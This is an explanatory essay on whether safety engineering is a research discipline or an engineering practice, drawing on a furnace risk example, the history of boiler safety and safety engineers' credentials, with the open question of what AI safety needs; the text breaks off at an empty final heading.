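# Is safety engineering a research discipline or an engineering practice, and which does AI safety need?

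## What safety engineers do

Safety engineering is the work of finding the ways a system could cause harm, and designing, checking and operating it so that it does not. The system may be an airliner, a reactor, a chemical plant or a missile, together with the software that controls it and the people who run it. Its rigorous forms mostly date from after the Second World War and developed separately in each industry because the problems differed. In *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003), Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, compared them. She found that aircraft makers give each component a reliability target and change their designs slowly enough to learn from every accident. Nuclear operators put several independent barriers between the fuel and the public and rely on being able to shut the plant down, an option a pilot in flight does not always have. Chemical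 companies came to the subject through their insurers, and they often analyse hazards late, when adding a protective device is the only affordable change left.

Safety engineers' vocabulary is more uniform than their methods. A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, and residual risk is what remains after all protective measures are in place. A standard is an agreed document that sets out the methods and evidence required for a class of systems. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The US Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines hazard and risk similarly.

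### A furnace whose fuel valve may stick

In a refinery furnace, gas burners heat oil flowing through steel tubes. The oil carries heat away from the tubes, so if it stops flowing, the gas has to stop too, or the tubes overheat and burst. The gas line has a shut-off valve for this purpose, but the valve may stick open.

This, or something very close to it, happened in a furnace at a PBF Energy refinery on 21 January 2023. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2023), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, reported that a fault elsewhere shut the unit down automatically and the flow through the tubes stopped, but a fuel gas control valve did not fully close and the burners kept firing. The tubes heated past 1,400°F and one ruptured.

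The hazard here is the burners firing while nothing flows. A stuck valve is a failure, but by itself it hurts nobody. A furnace can run for months with its shut-off valve jammed open, because the valve is supposed to be open in normal running. Engineers call this a hidden failure because nobody notices it until they need the part. An evident failure shows itself in ordinary operation. A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer compares an evident failure to a flat tyre on the road and a hidden one to a flat spare in the boot, in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Evident failures can be just as violent, but operators notice them and can investigate and fix them.

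Hidden failures happen often enough to be counted. Offshore risers are the pipes that bring oil and gas up from the seabed, and British operators must report every failure of their emergency shut-off valves, whether it was found in a test or a real emergency. A preliminary survey, summarised in FABIG's *HSE RR1072*, found about 180 such failures.

How likely is the accident? Every number in this example is invented. Suppose the valve jams open about once in 25 years of service, and technicians test it once a year. A jam can come at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for six months, and the chance of finding the valve jammed at a random moment is 1/25 × 1/2, or 1 in 50. (In general, a part that fails at a rate λ per year, with a test every T years, is out of action about λT/2 of the time.) Suppose also that flow through the tubes fails once every two years, that a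 tube then bursts half the time before an operator can shut off the gas by hand, and that one burst in five kills somebody. Multiplying these,

1/2 × 1/50 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/1,000,

which is a one in a thousand chance of a death each year.

Safety engineers start their estimates from records, but the records often don't cover the case at hand. HSE's *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017) lists the British safety regulator's standard failure rates for decisions about building near hazardous sites. The regulator warns that the rates may leave out factors relevant to other kinds of assessment. Where the document has no rate, the inspector estimates one after talking to specialists.

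The next step is to place the risk on a matrix, a grid with likelihood down one side and severity along the top. This is the Department of Defense's version:

| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
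| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A death or a loss of $10 million or more counts as catastrophic, which settles the column. The row is harder to choose. Over a furnace life of 30 years (also invented), a chance of one in a thousand a year comes to about 3 in 100. That seems to fit the Department of Defense's description of "Remote" as unlikely but possible in the life of an item. But a speaker who explained the matrix to the NDIA, a US defence industry association, gave Remote a numerical range of one in a million to one in a thousand. On that scale the furnace belongs at least one row higher, where every catastrophic cell is marked High. The department generally prefers numbers to words when good numbers exist, so the furnace should be rated High.

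### Adding protections

The Department of Defense ranks protections by how well they tend to work. The best option is a different design without the hazard. The next is a change that makes an accident less likely or less severe, followed by devices that interrupt the accident, and then alarms. Signs, procedures, training and protective clothing rank last, and the department advises against relying on them alone where someone could die.

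For the furnace, the best option might be to heat the oil with steam from elsewhere in the plant and have no flame at all. Suppose the plant already exists and that would mean rebuilding half of it. The engineers instead install a second shut-off valve on the same gas line, and the technicians test both valves four times a year. Quarterly tests cut the average unnoticed jam to six weeks, so the chance that a given valve is stuck falls from 1 in 50 to 1 in 200. It is tempting to multiply again and say that both are stuck 1 time in 40,000. That would be right only if the valves failed independently, and they don't quite: the same dirty gas runs through both, and the same technician may reassemble both wrongly. Suppose that when one valve has jammed, the other has jammed too in 1 case out of 25. Then both fail together 1 time in 5,000, and the yearly chance of a death becomes

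1/2 × 1/5,000 × 1/2 × 1/5 = 1/100,000.

The engineers might also add a temperature alarm, but the estimate doesn't include any reduction in risk from it, probably because people can misinterpret a warning. Before the PBF accident, staff had taken infrared readings of the tubes. PBF later concluded that the readings were probably accurate but that people had misinterpreted them, so nobody used them to lower the temperature.

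Companies do install devices like these, but sometimes only after an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2022) attributed another accident, at a Valero plant, to a furnace tube that overheated and burst. Operators had lit the burners, and the equipment did not prevent them from doing so before oil was flowing through all four sets of tubes. Valero then changed the controls so that no burner lights until the flow through every set exceeds a minimum.

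Adding equipment is still a second-best way to make a design safe. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) ranks redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to do it. It gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off in 1966 and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The second valve on the furnace can also create a hazard, though a smaller one. It can close when nothing is wrong, and somebody then has to relight the burners, which is the operation that went wrong at Valero.

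### The residual risk, and who accepts it

The residual risk is 1 in 100,000 a year, down from 1 in 1,000. The engineer writing for MIRI estimates that well-run US refineries routinely accept a single risk of up to very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year, so the furnace failed that standard before the changes and passes it now. The military matrix is stricter. Over 30 years the residual risk is about 3 in 10,000, which is still in the Remote row, where a catastrophic risk is rated Serious. The 30-year risk would have to fall below one in a million to count as Improbable and be rated Medium. The speaker at the NDIA said a committee set that threshold, borrowing a figure from the munitions world that had "seemed unapproachable".

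Someone still has to decide whether to run the furnace after the risk has been calculated. Under the military standard, a designated official must accept the risk before the system exposes anyone to it. For Serious and High risks, a representative of the users must also formally agree.

The arithmetic also doesn't cover anything the analysts failed to think of. On 19 November 2023, a furnace fire at Marathon's renewable fuels plant in Martinez, California, seriously burned an operator. A misaligned valve had sent material around the furnace instead of through it. The safety system did not detect the low flow, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that Marathon had not identified this possibility in its hazard analysis. In the invented example, two perfect valves would not help in that situation, because they would receive no signal to close.

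A safety case for the furnace would have to set out the hazard, the test records, the reasons for trusting the flow sensor, the allowance for both valves failing together, and the residual risk. It would also name the feed and the operating conditions it covers. If the owner switched the plant from crude oil to vegetable oil, someone would have to go through the argument again. Accidents also prompt changes to standards. After the Martinez fire, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Marathon Martinez Renewable Fuels Fire* (2025) recommended revising API RP 556, the American Petroleum Institute's guidance on controls and protective systems for gas-fired heaters.

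### Safety and reliability

Most of the furnace calculation was about the reliability of a valve, meaning the probability that it does what its specification requires over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is a property of the whole system. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) calls statements about the safety of a valve meaningless without knowledge of where it sits in the system. A gas valve that never sticks is very reliable, but it doesn't make the furnace any safer if the sensor that should trigger it is on the wrong pipe.

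Her clearest case is an accident at a chemical reactor in England in which nothing broke. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. Its programmers had been told to make it sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if any fault appeared. When a signal came in that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls, as specified. It had just added catalyst and had only begun to turn up the cooling water, so the water stayed at a trickle. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Opening the water valve before the catalyst valve would have prevented the accident, while using better parts would not have.

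Safety and reliability can also conflict. Shutting a furnace down at the first odd reading makes it safer but less reliable as a source of hot oil. A tank built to withstand higher pressure bursts less often but may do more damage when it does.

### The main methods

Four methods are common in safety engineering. In fault tree analysis, engineers start from an accident, such as the burners firing without flow, and work backwards through the combinations of events that could cause it. According to TU Delft, the US Air Force commissioned the method to prevent accidental missile launches. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers work forwards, taking each part in turn and asking how it can fail and what would follow. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team works through the plant drawings and asks at each point what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow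 in the wrong direction. In STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Leveson based on her theory of accidents, engineers examine each command that a person or a computer can give and ask when giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous.

The reactor accident shows why one method is rarely enough. No parts broke, so an analyst who listed only broken parts would have missed it.

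### How system safety became a field

System safety is the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system. It developed from work on ballistic missiles. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and investigators blamed most of the accidents on pilots. Missiles had no pilots, so their accidents could not be blamed on pilots. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet entering service. In one case, the designers had sized the counterweights of the silo elevator only for raising a fuelled missile to fire it. They had not considered that the elevator would also have to lower a fuelled missile after a drill, and the missile fell the last five feet.

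Each designer on those projects had been responsible for the safety of their own part, but many of the problems came from how the parts interacted. The older practice of waiting for a crash, investigating it and fixing the cause was also unsuitable for nuclear weapons. In 1962 the Air Force published the first military specification on system safety, and the Minuteman missile became the first weapon with a formal system safety programme in its contract.

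A professional society followed. Rex Gordon, the society's historian, dates its founding to 4 December 1963, when about 40 people gathered in a lecture hall at the University of Southern California, where the Air Force was paying for a course on how to carry out its new requirements. Roger Lockwood, who taught there, announced that he had a charter for an Aerospace System Safety Society and invited those present to join for two dollars. Ten did. (The International System Safety Society, as it is now called, gives 1 December 1963 in one part of its own history and 1962 in another.)

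In 1969, the military standard MIL-STD-882 made system safety programmes mandatory across the Department of Defense's purchases. The department dropped its military standards in 1994 in favour of commercial ones, found no commercial equivalent for this one, and brought it back in a weaker form. The 2012 edition restored the detailed task descriptions. The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to the standard's High risk category in local safety rules.

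### System safety and workplace safety

Many people with "safety" in their job title work in workplace safety, also called industrial or occupational safety, which protects employees from injury on the job. They usually deal with an existing plant and hazards known for decades, and much of their work consists of inspections, training and enforcing legal rules. System safety engineers work mainly on new systems, start before there is a design, and consider harm to outsiders, equipment and the mission as well as to employees. At the refinery, workplace safety staff would check that the operator beside the furnace wears fire-resistant clothing, while system safety engineers would work out whether the furnace can explode. Job statistics combine the two groups, so it is hard to say how many people work in system safety or what training they have.

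Separating system safety from industrial safety can itself lead to accidents. Leveson cites a contractor that had 26 accidents in two years while building satellites, including two involving a forklift and two involving a crane hook. The system safety team had never looked at manufacturing, because industrial safety was supposed to cover it.

Work of this kind can be seen as a research discipline, whose main product is new general knowledge, or as an engineering practice, whose main product is a working system or a decision about one. AI safety is the work of preventing harm from AI systems, especially the most capable ones. It developed as a research field, and its employers hire largely for research ability. The question here is whether controlling advanced AI needs this emphasis on research or more people who do what the furnace's engineers do.

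## What separates a research discipline from an engineering practice

Other researchers judge the work in a research discipline, whereas engineering work is judged by its results and by the reviewers accountable for them. The furnace engineers were plainly practitioners. Their job was to make one furnace safe enough to run, so it didn't matter that they learned nothing of interest outside the refinery. Most cases are less clear, and five tests help to classify them.

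| Test | Research discipline | Engineering practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the work produces | New general knowledge | A working system, or a decision about one |
| What counts as success | Peers find the result new and correct | The system does its job and hurts nobody |
| Where the knowledge sits | Publications | Standards, company records and experienced people |
| How people show competence | Published work and the opinion of other researchers | Licences, supervised experience and a track record |
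| Who answers for failure | Usually nobody, beyond a loss of reputation | A named engineer, manager or company |

Different aims lead to different attitudes. *Is this a science problem, or an engineering problem?*, a discussion of the engineer Eric Drexler's views, gives a neat example. A scientist who finds five theories that fit the data is more uncertain than before, while an engineer who finds five designs that meet the requirement can pick the cheapest. (Safety engineers are sometimes in the scientist's position. Five possible explanations of an accident are worse than one.)

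The last test probably affects people's behaviour most. Leveson (1994) pointed out in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* that many US government standards required a critical project to have at least one licensed professional engineer. People in certain posts, such as system safety manager, had to be licensed and accept responsibility for the quality of the engineering. The software engineers on the same projects faced no similar requirement.

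A field can count as research by some of these tests and as practice by others. Medicine has thousands of journals, and medical students traditionally spend two years on sciences such as physiology before they see many patients. But a doctor's main product is a treated patient, and doctors need a licence and are held responsible if they harm someone through carelessness. Medicine is a practice with a large research discipline attached, and some doctors move from one to the other. So the existence of safety journals and professors doesn't show that safety engineering is a research discipline.

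Some jobs combine research and practice. Vincenti's *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* (2001) describes research engineers who use experiment and theory together to find out how well a theory will work for designers. They produce general knowledge, as researchers do, but they share the practitioner's concern with whether a theory is good enough to design with.

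### Engineering knowledge is more than applied science

A common view is that scientists find out how the world works and engineers apply the findings. *Working in the Penumbra of Understanding*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, links the popularity of this "linear model" to Vannevar Bush's 1945 manifesto for federal research funding in the United States. If the model were right, we would get safer machines by doing more science and waiting for engineers to apply it.

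Walter Vincenti's *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990) argues that engineering is more than applied science. Vincenti was a leading aeronautical engineer before he turned to history (*Invention & Technology*, "What Engineers Know"). In one of the book's five cases from aviation, engineers had to specify how an aeroplane should handle. Pilots could tell whether an aeroplane handled well but couldn't put it in numbers, so engineers and test pilots spent years turning those judgements into quantities, such as how hard the pilot must pull the stick for a given acceleration. Physical theory alone can't supply the right force, because it depends on what pilots can do and what they prefer.

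Theory could not yet predict propeller performance well enough, so between 1916 and 1926 William Durand and Everett Lesley at Stanford tested propellers in a wind tunnel, changing one feature of the shape at a time. Designers used their data for years. This work was research because it produced general knowledge, even though it explained very little.

*The Nature of Technological Knowledge* summarises Vincenti's categories of what designers know, which include basic design concepts, criteria and specifications, and theoretical tools. Only some of this knowledge comes from science. *Methods as a form of engineering knowledge* (2025) argues that the list should also include methods, meaning explicit knowledge of how to carry out a procedure. Much of what safety engineers know takes this form. A HAZOP, for instance, is a procedure for examining plant drawings for hazards.

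Vincenti also distinguished normal design from radical design. In normal design, engineers know at the start how the device works and how its parts are usually arranged. In radical design, they don't know one or both of these things. A new refinery furnace is a normal design. The first jet engines, in the 1930s, were radical because engineers had no settled layout to start from and could not be confident that the engine would work. Many projects fall in between, with a new part inside a familiar machine.

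Wikipedia's article on *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* notes that all five cases concern normal design. They are good evidence that practice generates knowledge of its own, but they don't show how much it can generate when the device is radically new.

### Tacit knowledge

Some of what engineers know is tacit: they can use it but can't fully put it into words. Vincenti's fifth case was the change to flush rivets, which lie level with an aircraft's skin. A drawing can give the angle of the hole, but a mechanic learns through practice how hard to press on the back of the rivet. An experienced safety engineer who looks at a plant drawing and feels that something is wrong may be using the same kind of knowledge. Companies can't write this knowledge into a standard, and they lose it when the people who have it retire.

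Donald Schön's *From Technical Rationality to Reflection-in-Action* (1983) criticises the belief that professionals solve problems by applying scientific theory and technique, which he called "technical rationality". He thought universities had built this belief into their organisation by teaching students the science before the skills and giving people who create theory higher status than those who use it. In engineering schools, he wrote, engineering scientists tend to use that status to promote values that differ from the profession's.

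Schön's main objection was that the theory of problem solving leaves out how people decide what the problem is. Engineers can calculate the best way to build a road once somebody has decided which road to build, but there is no technique for making that decision, and the road may destroy a neighbourhood. Some cases are also unlike any in the textbooks, and people sometimes disagree about what they want. Schön compared professional work to a landscape where research-based methods work on the high, firm ground but not in the swamp below, which tends to contain the problems people care about most.

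Operations research was one of his examples. Mathematicians helped the Allies hunt submarines in the Second World War, and their successors built models of almost everything. The models worked for inventory control but generally failed for housing policy and criminal justice, where many modellers kept using them anyway.

This fits safety engineering fairly well. Better calculations would not have prevented the Martinez fire, because the analysts had never thought of the misaligned valve. Schön's argument shows that theory is not enough, but it doesn't follow that experience is enough, especially in a situation that nobody has experienced. Practitioners who work on messy problems told him that they relied partly on trial and error, which is dangerous when an error can cause an explosion.

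### Steam boilers

High-pressure steam was new in 1800 and routine by 1915. People recorded many of the deaths in between, so we can ask whether research or engineering practice made it safer.

James Watt's engines ran on steam at 5 to 15 pounds per square inch, and he opposed higher pressures because he expected explosions. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built higher-pressure engines. In Vincenti's terms, the principle of the boiler was old, but nobody had a proven layout for these pressures. On 8 September 1803, one of the new boilers exploded at Greenwich. The boy who knew how to run the engine had left to catch eels, and a labourer stopped it without releasing the safety valve, according to a history by Richard Hills quoted in *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005).

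The worst early losses were on American steamboats. The US Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 explosions between 1816 and 1848 killed 2,562 people, a figure that Leveson cites. Totals like this make it hard to see whether boilers were getting safer, because traffic on the western rivers grew about 55-fold between 1825 and 1860. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, divided explosions and deaths on those rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly rates gives this:

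| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 | 24 |
| 1830–39 | 2.7 | 29 |
| 1840–49 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 1850–52 | 0.8 | 12 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The early rows are based on few accidents (about four in 1825), and 1830 alone accounts for over a third of the death rate for its decade. Still, the explosion rate fell by roughly three quarters between the late 1820s and the 1840s.

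Research is one possible cause of that fall. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed 40 to 60 people, depending on the account. The Treasury then paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, a body founded in 1824 to promote the mechanical arts. Historians generally consider this the first federal grant for scientific research. Over the next few years a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested boilers and deliberately blew some up in a quarry. Many people believed that water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded. The team disproved this and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure. They also found that squirting water into very hot steam lowered the pressure, although the usual theory predicted a violent rise.

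This was good research, but it came too late and reached too few people to explain much of the early improvement. Outside the Institute's own journal, only 500 copies of the report were printed, and few people on the rivers knew of it. A government report with long extracts from it came out only in 1849, in 10,000 copies. Congress drew on the experiments for a safety law in 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect from that law. It gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected.

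Practice is the better explanation. Boilermakers and mechanics machined parts more exactly and made boilers quicker to clean and less often in need of it. They also knew that explosions tended to follow low water, but not why. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main shaft and stopped with the boat while the fire kept burning. By about 1850 many boats had a "doctor pump" that kept running at the dock.

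Explosions fell again after a second law in 1852. It required inspectors to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors could also license engineers and order repairs, and boats had to carry a safety valve in a locked case to prevent tampering. Langlois and colleagues estimated the law's effect after allowing for the existing trend and some changes in the fleet. Taken at face value, their main model implies about 65 per cent fewer explosions per person-mile and 83 per cent fewer deaths.

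Those percentages are approximate because doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler heads all spread at about the same time, and the statistics can't fully separate their effects from the law's.

The estimated benefit also shrank over time. In 1853 the explosion rate was less than a quarter of what the earlier trend predicted, but by 1860 it was a little over half the predicted rate, because the earlier trend was already downward.

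The 1852 law also led to a direct trial of a device that came out of the laboratory. Bache believed that heat was the root cause of explosions and that the ordinary safety valve was therefore defective, because it responds to pressure. Cadwallader Evans, a son of Oliver Evans, worked for years on a "safety guard" in which a special alloy melted and set off an alarm when the boiler got too hot. Bernhardt (2008), in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*, found that the Treasury had put the guards on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. They apparently did not work well. Engineers on the boats called them "intolerable nuisances" and resisted them, partly because they resented losing control of their machinery. The guards were gone by the early 1860s.

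Langlois and colleagues nevertheless suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since their model includes no measure of research, and they credit the improvement after 1852 especially to the water-pressure test, which was older than the Franklin Institute's experiments. The French already used the test, and a Philadelphia committee had recommended it in the 1820s, comparing it to the way gunmakers tested their barrels. The research probably helped by discrediting bad theories and persuading Congress to act, but it is hard to measure how much either contributed.

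### Insurers and codes

Practice did less well with British boilers on land. The historian Peter Bartrip, in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, gives 209 recorded deaths in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better record-keeping accounts for some of the rise, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than the horsepower of the engines. Decades of experience had not made the average boiler safer, perhaps because many owners did not understand their boilers and hired people who understood them even less. Some attendants put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure.

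In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, partly to keep the government from inspecting them. Companies that combined inspection with insurance appeared from 1859. They also collected knowledge, such as the short accounts of explosions that an inspection company gathered for its own use and Marten published in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (1872).

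Inspected boilers had a good record, but the firms that signed up for inspection may already have been the careful ones. In 1870, fewer than 20,000 of Britain's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers were under independent inspection. An inspector who found a dangerous boiler could refuse to insure it but could not shut it down.

Deaths then fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 31 a year in 1882–85, while boiler use kept growing. Bartrip finds this hard to explain. Inspection may have contributed, as may better riveting, more careful managers, better medical care and an 1880 law that made employers liable for some injuries. Perhaps most importantly, boilermakers began replacing wrought iron with mild steel in 1865. Most of these are improvements in practice, although the steel depended on advances in metallurgy made elsewhere.

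In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States, which had about twice the population. Leveson attributes the British figure to high standards that were finally enforced. That explanation seems too simple for most of the period. According to Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, the French government set standards for boilers, while the British government left industrialists to regulate themselves. Britain's 1882 law on boiler explosions provided for official inquiries after accidents but did not require inspections or licences.

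The 1852 US law covered only steamboats, and no state had a legal boiler code in the nineteenth century, according to *Engineering History* from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the ten years after ASME was founded in 1880, as owners raised the pressure to get more work out of them. In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Inspectors had checked the boiler's exterior about a month earlier, the New England Historical Society reports. ASME began work on a boiler code in 1911 and published the 114-page first edition in 1915.

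The code turned scattered experience into a standard that any manufacturer could follow. The 1905 figures are too early to show how many lives it saved, but they show that deaths could fall substantially without such a code.

### A hypothesis and the main objection to it

Vincenti's distinction suggests the hypothesis that practice is enough for normal design but radical design needs research. The steamboats fit the first claim, because their engines had reached a settled form by the end of the 1830s and builders and inspectors then made them much safer with little new theory. Leveson comes close to the second when she writes that rudimentary knowledge was enough for low-pressure engines but safe high-pressure engines required a deeper scientific foundation.

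Her better evidence comes from software. Engineers had long protected hardware against random breakdowns by installing several copies of a part and using the majority result. They applied the idea to aircraft software by having separate teams write versions of the same program. This works only if the programs fail independently, the same assumption that caused trouble with the two furnace valves. Several experiments cast doubt on that assumption, although most computerised airliners of the time already relied on the technique. Research exposed a weakness that engineers had brought with them from hardware design, and did so without an aircraft having to crash.

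Engineers can also avoid some of the problem by keeping the new part small. When the Canadian utility Ontario Hydro put a nuclear shutdown system under computer control, it used about 6,000 lines of very simple code and kept safety principles from the older hardware. The equivalent British system at Sizewell B had 100,000 lines, which Leveson thought was too many for anyone to verify rigorously.

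The most serious objection to the hypothesis is that engineers have often made things safe before they understood them. River mechanics learned to fear low water without a correct theory of explosions. The water-pressure test needs no theory, because a boiler that holds one and a half times its working pressure is probably strong enough for now, whatever makes boilers burst. The safety guard, which had the best scientific backing of any device, was a failure. If high-pressure boilers were once a radical design, engineers seem to have handled a radical design mostly through practice alone.

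This is a strong objection, but it depends on two features of boilers. First, they failed often, and each explosion killed a limited number of people, so engineers could learn from hundreds of accidents. Even so, it took them most of a century, and thousands of people died. Second, inspectors could safely provoke a failure with pressurized water. Water barely compresses, so a boiler that splits during the test does little damage, and the test strains the metal in much the same way as steam does. Engineers can't count on these advantages if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if a system can pass its tests and then behave differently in use. They then need research to learn what accidents and pressure tests taught them about boilers. The main dispute is whether advanced AI is such a case.

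## How safety engineers are trained, certified and hired

Safety engineers usually start with a bachelor's degree in engineering, then do supervised work and earn certificates and sometimes a licence. None of these steps requires a doctorate or published research.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Health and Safety Engineers*, the US government's profile of the occupation, reports 23,800 jobs in 2024. Median pay was $109,660, slightly above the figure for all engineers. Manufacturers employed 23 per cent of these engineers, government 11 per cent and construction firms 9 per cent. Recruits need neither a licence nor experience in a related job.

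These statistics mix system safety with workplace safety. The duties include reviewing plans for new machinery, but most concern workplace safety, such as inspecting equipment and improving employee safety programmes. The category excludes mining safety engineers, and the government separately counts occupational health and safety specialists, whose work overlaps with that of safety engineers. An engineer who draws fault trees for aircraft controls may well be counted as an aerospace engineer.

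The Bureau of Labor Statistics also classifies safety engineering as a job that needs no on-the-job training to reach competence. The rest of the evidence suggests that it does need some, so the classification may cover only formal training programmes.

### Degrees in safety

Students can also take a degree in safety itself, though few universities offer one. ABET, which accredits American degrees in engineering and related subjects, treats safety as an applied science. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Applied and Natural Science Programs* (2025) names the American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) as the lead society for safety degrees. Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university, announced that its degree in aerospace and occupational safety was one of 20 similar programmes in the country with ABET accreditation. A second body accredits some programmes in safety technology, according to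 ASSP's *Why Academic Standards Matter to the Safety Profession*.

Bachelor's students must study hazard control, risk management, law, accident investigation, statistics, leadership and how to train adults, and they finish with a large project. They must also study "business justification", presumably because safety staff have to persuade managers to pay for safety measures. The requirements don't name fault trees, HAZOP or software. Master's students must complete either a project or a research activity, so they can graduate without doing research.

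ABET, which accredits these degrees, accepts membership of professional societies, certificates or "extensive experience" as evidence that a teacher in a safety degree is competent. In a degree that combines environment, health and safety, it requires most of the core teachers to hold a doctorate. This is probably because the combined degree includes toxicology, epidemiology and pollution, which are closer to the natural sciences.

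### Licences and certificates

Experienced engineers can get a Professional Engineer licence from a US state. The licence lets them supervise other engineers, sign off projects and sell their services directly to the public. Safety engineers don't need one to start work, but Leveson noted that some US government standards required the system safety manager of a critical project to have one.

The best-known American certificate is the Certified Safety Professional (CSP), from the Board of Certified Safety Professionals (BCSP). Candidates need four years of experience in safety, health or environmental work, at least half of it professional-level work on prevention, according to BCSP's *Certified Safety Professional*. They also need one of several qualifying credentials. Their degree can be in any field, according to BCSP's *Credentials At-A-Glance*. Holders renew the certificate every five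 years through continuing education, without another exam, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. The same page lists accepted experience in areas as different as ergonomics and radiation protection, so a CSP may never have analysed a complex machine.

More specialised certificates exist for functional safety, which is the part of safety that depends on a protective system doing its job. The controls that shut off a furnace's gas when the oil stops flowing are an example. The main international standard, IEC 61508, requires everyone who works on such systems to be competent for their tasks. But it doesn't specify how to define or assess competence, as Generowicz (2013), in *How can we make better use of Competency Based Assessment*, points out. Several organisations set up certificates to fill the gap, including the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. This table compares its two certificates,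 as they stood in 2013, with the American licence and the CSP:

| Credential | Education | Experience | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Engineer licence | Engineering degree | Several years | Two exams |
| CSP | Bachelor's degree in any field | Four years | Exam, plus a qualifying credential |
| TÜV Rheinland Functional Safety Engineer | Engineering degree or equivalent | Three years in functional safety | Three-day course, then an exam |
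| TÜV Rheinland Functional Safety Expert | Qualified engineer | Ten years in functional safety | Review of the candidate's career, plus a complete course and exam that the candidate writes for others |

The organisations that certify functional safety engineers disagree about whether questions in the field have a single correct answer. TÜV Rheinland accepts that many do not, and in 2013 it refused to allow online courses because it wanted students to argue with each other and with their teachers. The board behind a rival certificate, the Certified Functional Safety Expert, teaches a fixed curriculum and requires a score of at least 80 per cent in a fixed exam.

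Generowicz, who holds the TÜV Rheinland expert certificate, argues that none of these credentials shows competence. An exam can test whether engineers can calculate how often a protective system will fail, or know that two valves can fail from the same cause. But it can't practically test whether they can judge whether a published failure rate applies to their plant, write a complete set of requirements or supervise a team.

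Generowicz attributes at least 90 per cent of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 to several mistakes in specification, design, installation or operation, not just to random equipment breakdowns. The calculations in the exams are largely about random breakdowns, so if the figure is right, the exams are best at testing a skill that would have prevented few of these accidents. Generowicz also thinks the underlying problems tend to be managerial, while almost all the courses are for technical staff.

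### Competence schemes

Some schemes try to assess competence more directly. The *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013) is guidance from the ISA Working Group, which includes the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) and three other British professional bodies. An independent safety assessor judges whether a system's safety requirements are adequate and whether the system meets them, and must be separate from the people who design and run it.

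The framework covers technical skills, knowledge of the industry and its standards, and behaviour. The behavioural requirements include resisting inappropriate influence and noticing when one's independence is under threat, which would be hard to examine on paper. It describes three levels:

- A supervised practitioner knows enough to work under someone else's supervision.
- A practitioner has shown enough experience to work alone.
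- An expert understands why things are done, knows how systems have failed in the past and can work in novel situations.

Assessors can support their claims of competence with past projects, training records, qualifications, work on standards or committees, and contributions to peer-reviewed papers or reports. Research can therefore help someone qualify, but it is optional. The ISA Working Group considers training useful but insufficient evidence of competence.

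SFIA, a framework that employers use to describe digital and IT skills, has seven levels of responsibility. Version 6 defines safety engineering only at levels 3 to 6. According to SFIA's *Safety engineering*, people at level 3 help to collect evidence and write up the results of hazard analyses. At level 4 they start to help identify hazards, at level 5 they analyse hazards and specify the architecture of safety-related systems, and at level 6 they take full responsibility for the analysis and the safety case.

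In SFIA, the skill is "not typically observed" at the two lowest levels. This suggests that people tend to come to safety engineering after learning to do something else, at least in software and electronics. But SFIA also omits the skill from the highest level, probably because people at that level run organisations instead of analysing hazards. Its absence from the lowest levels may therefore partly reflect how SFIA divides up work.

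### What practitioners say they rely on

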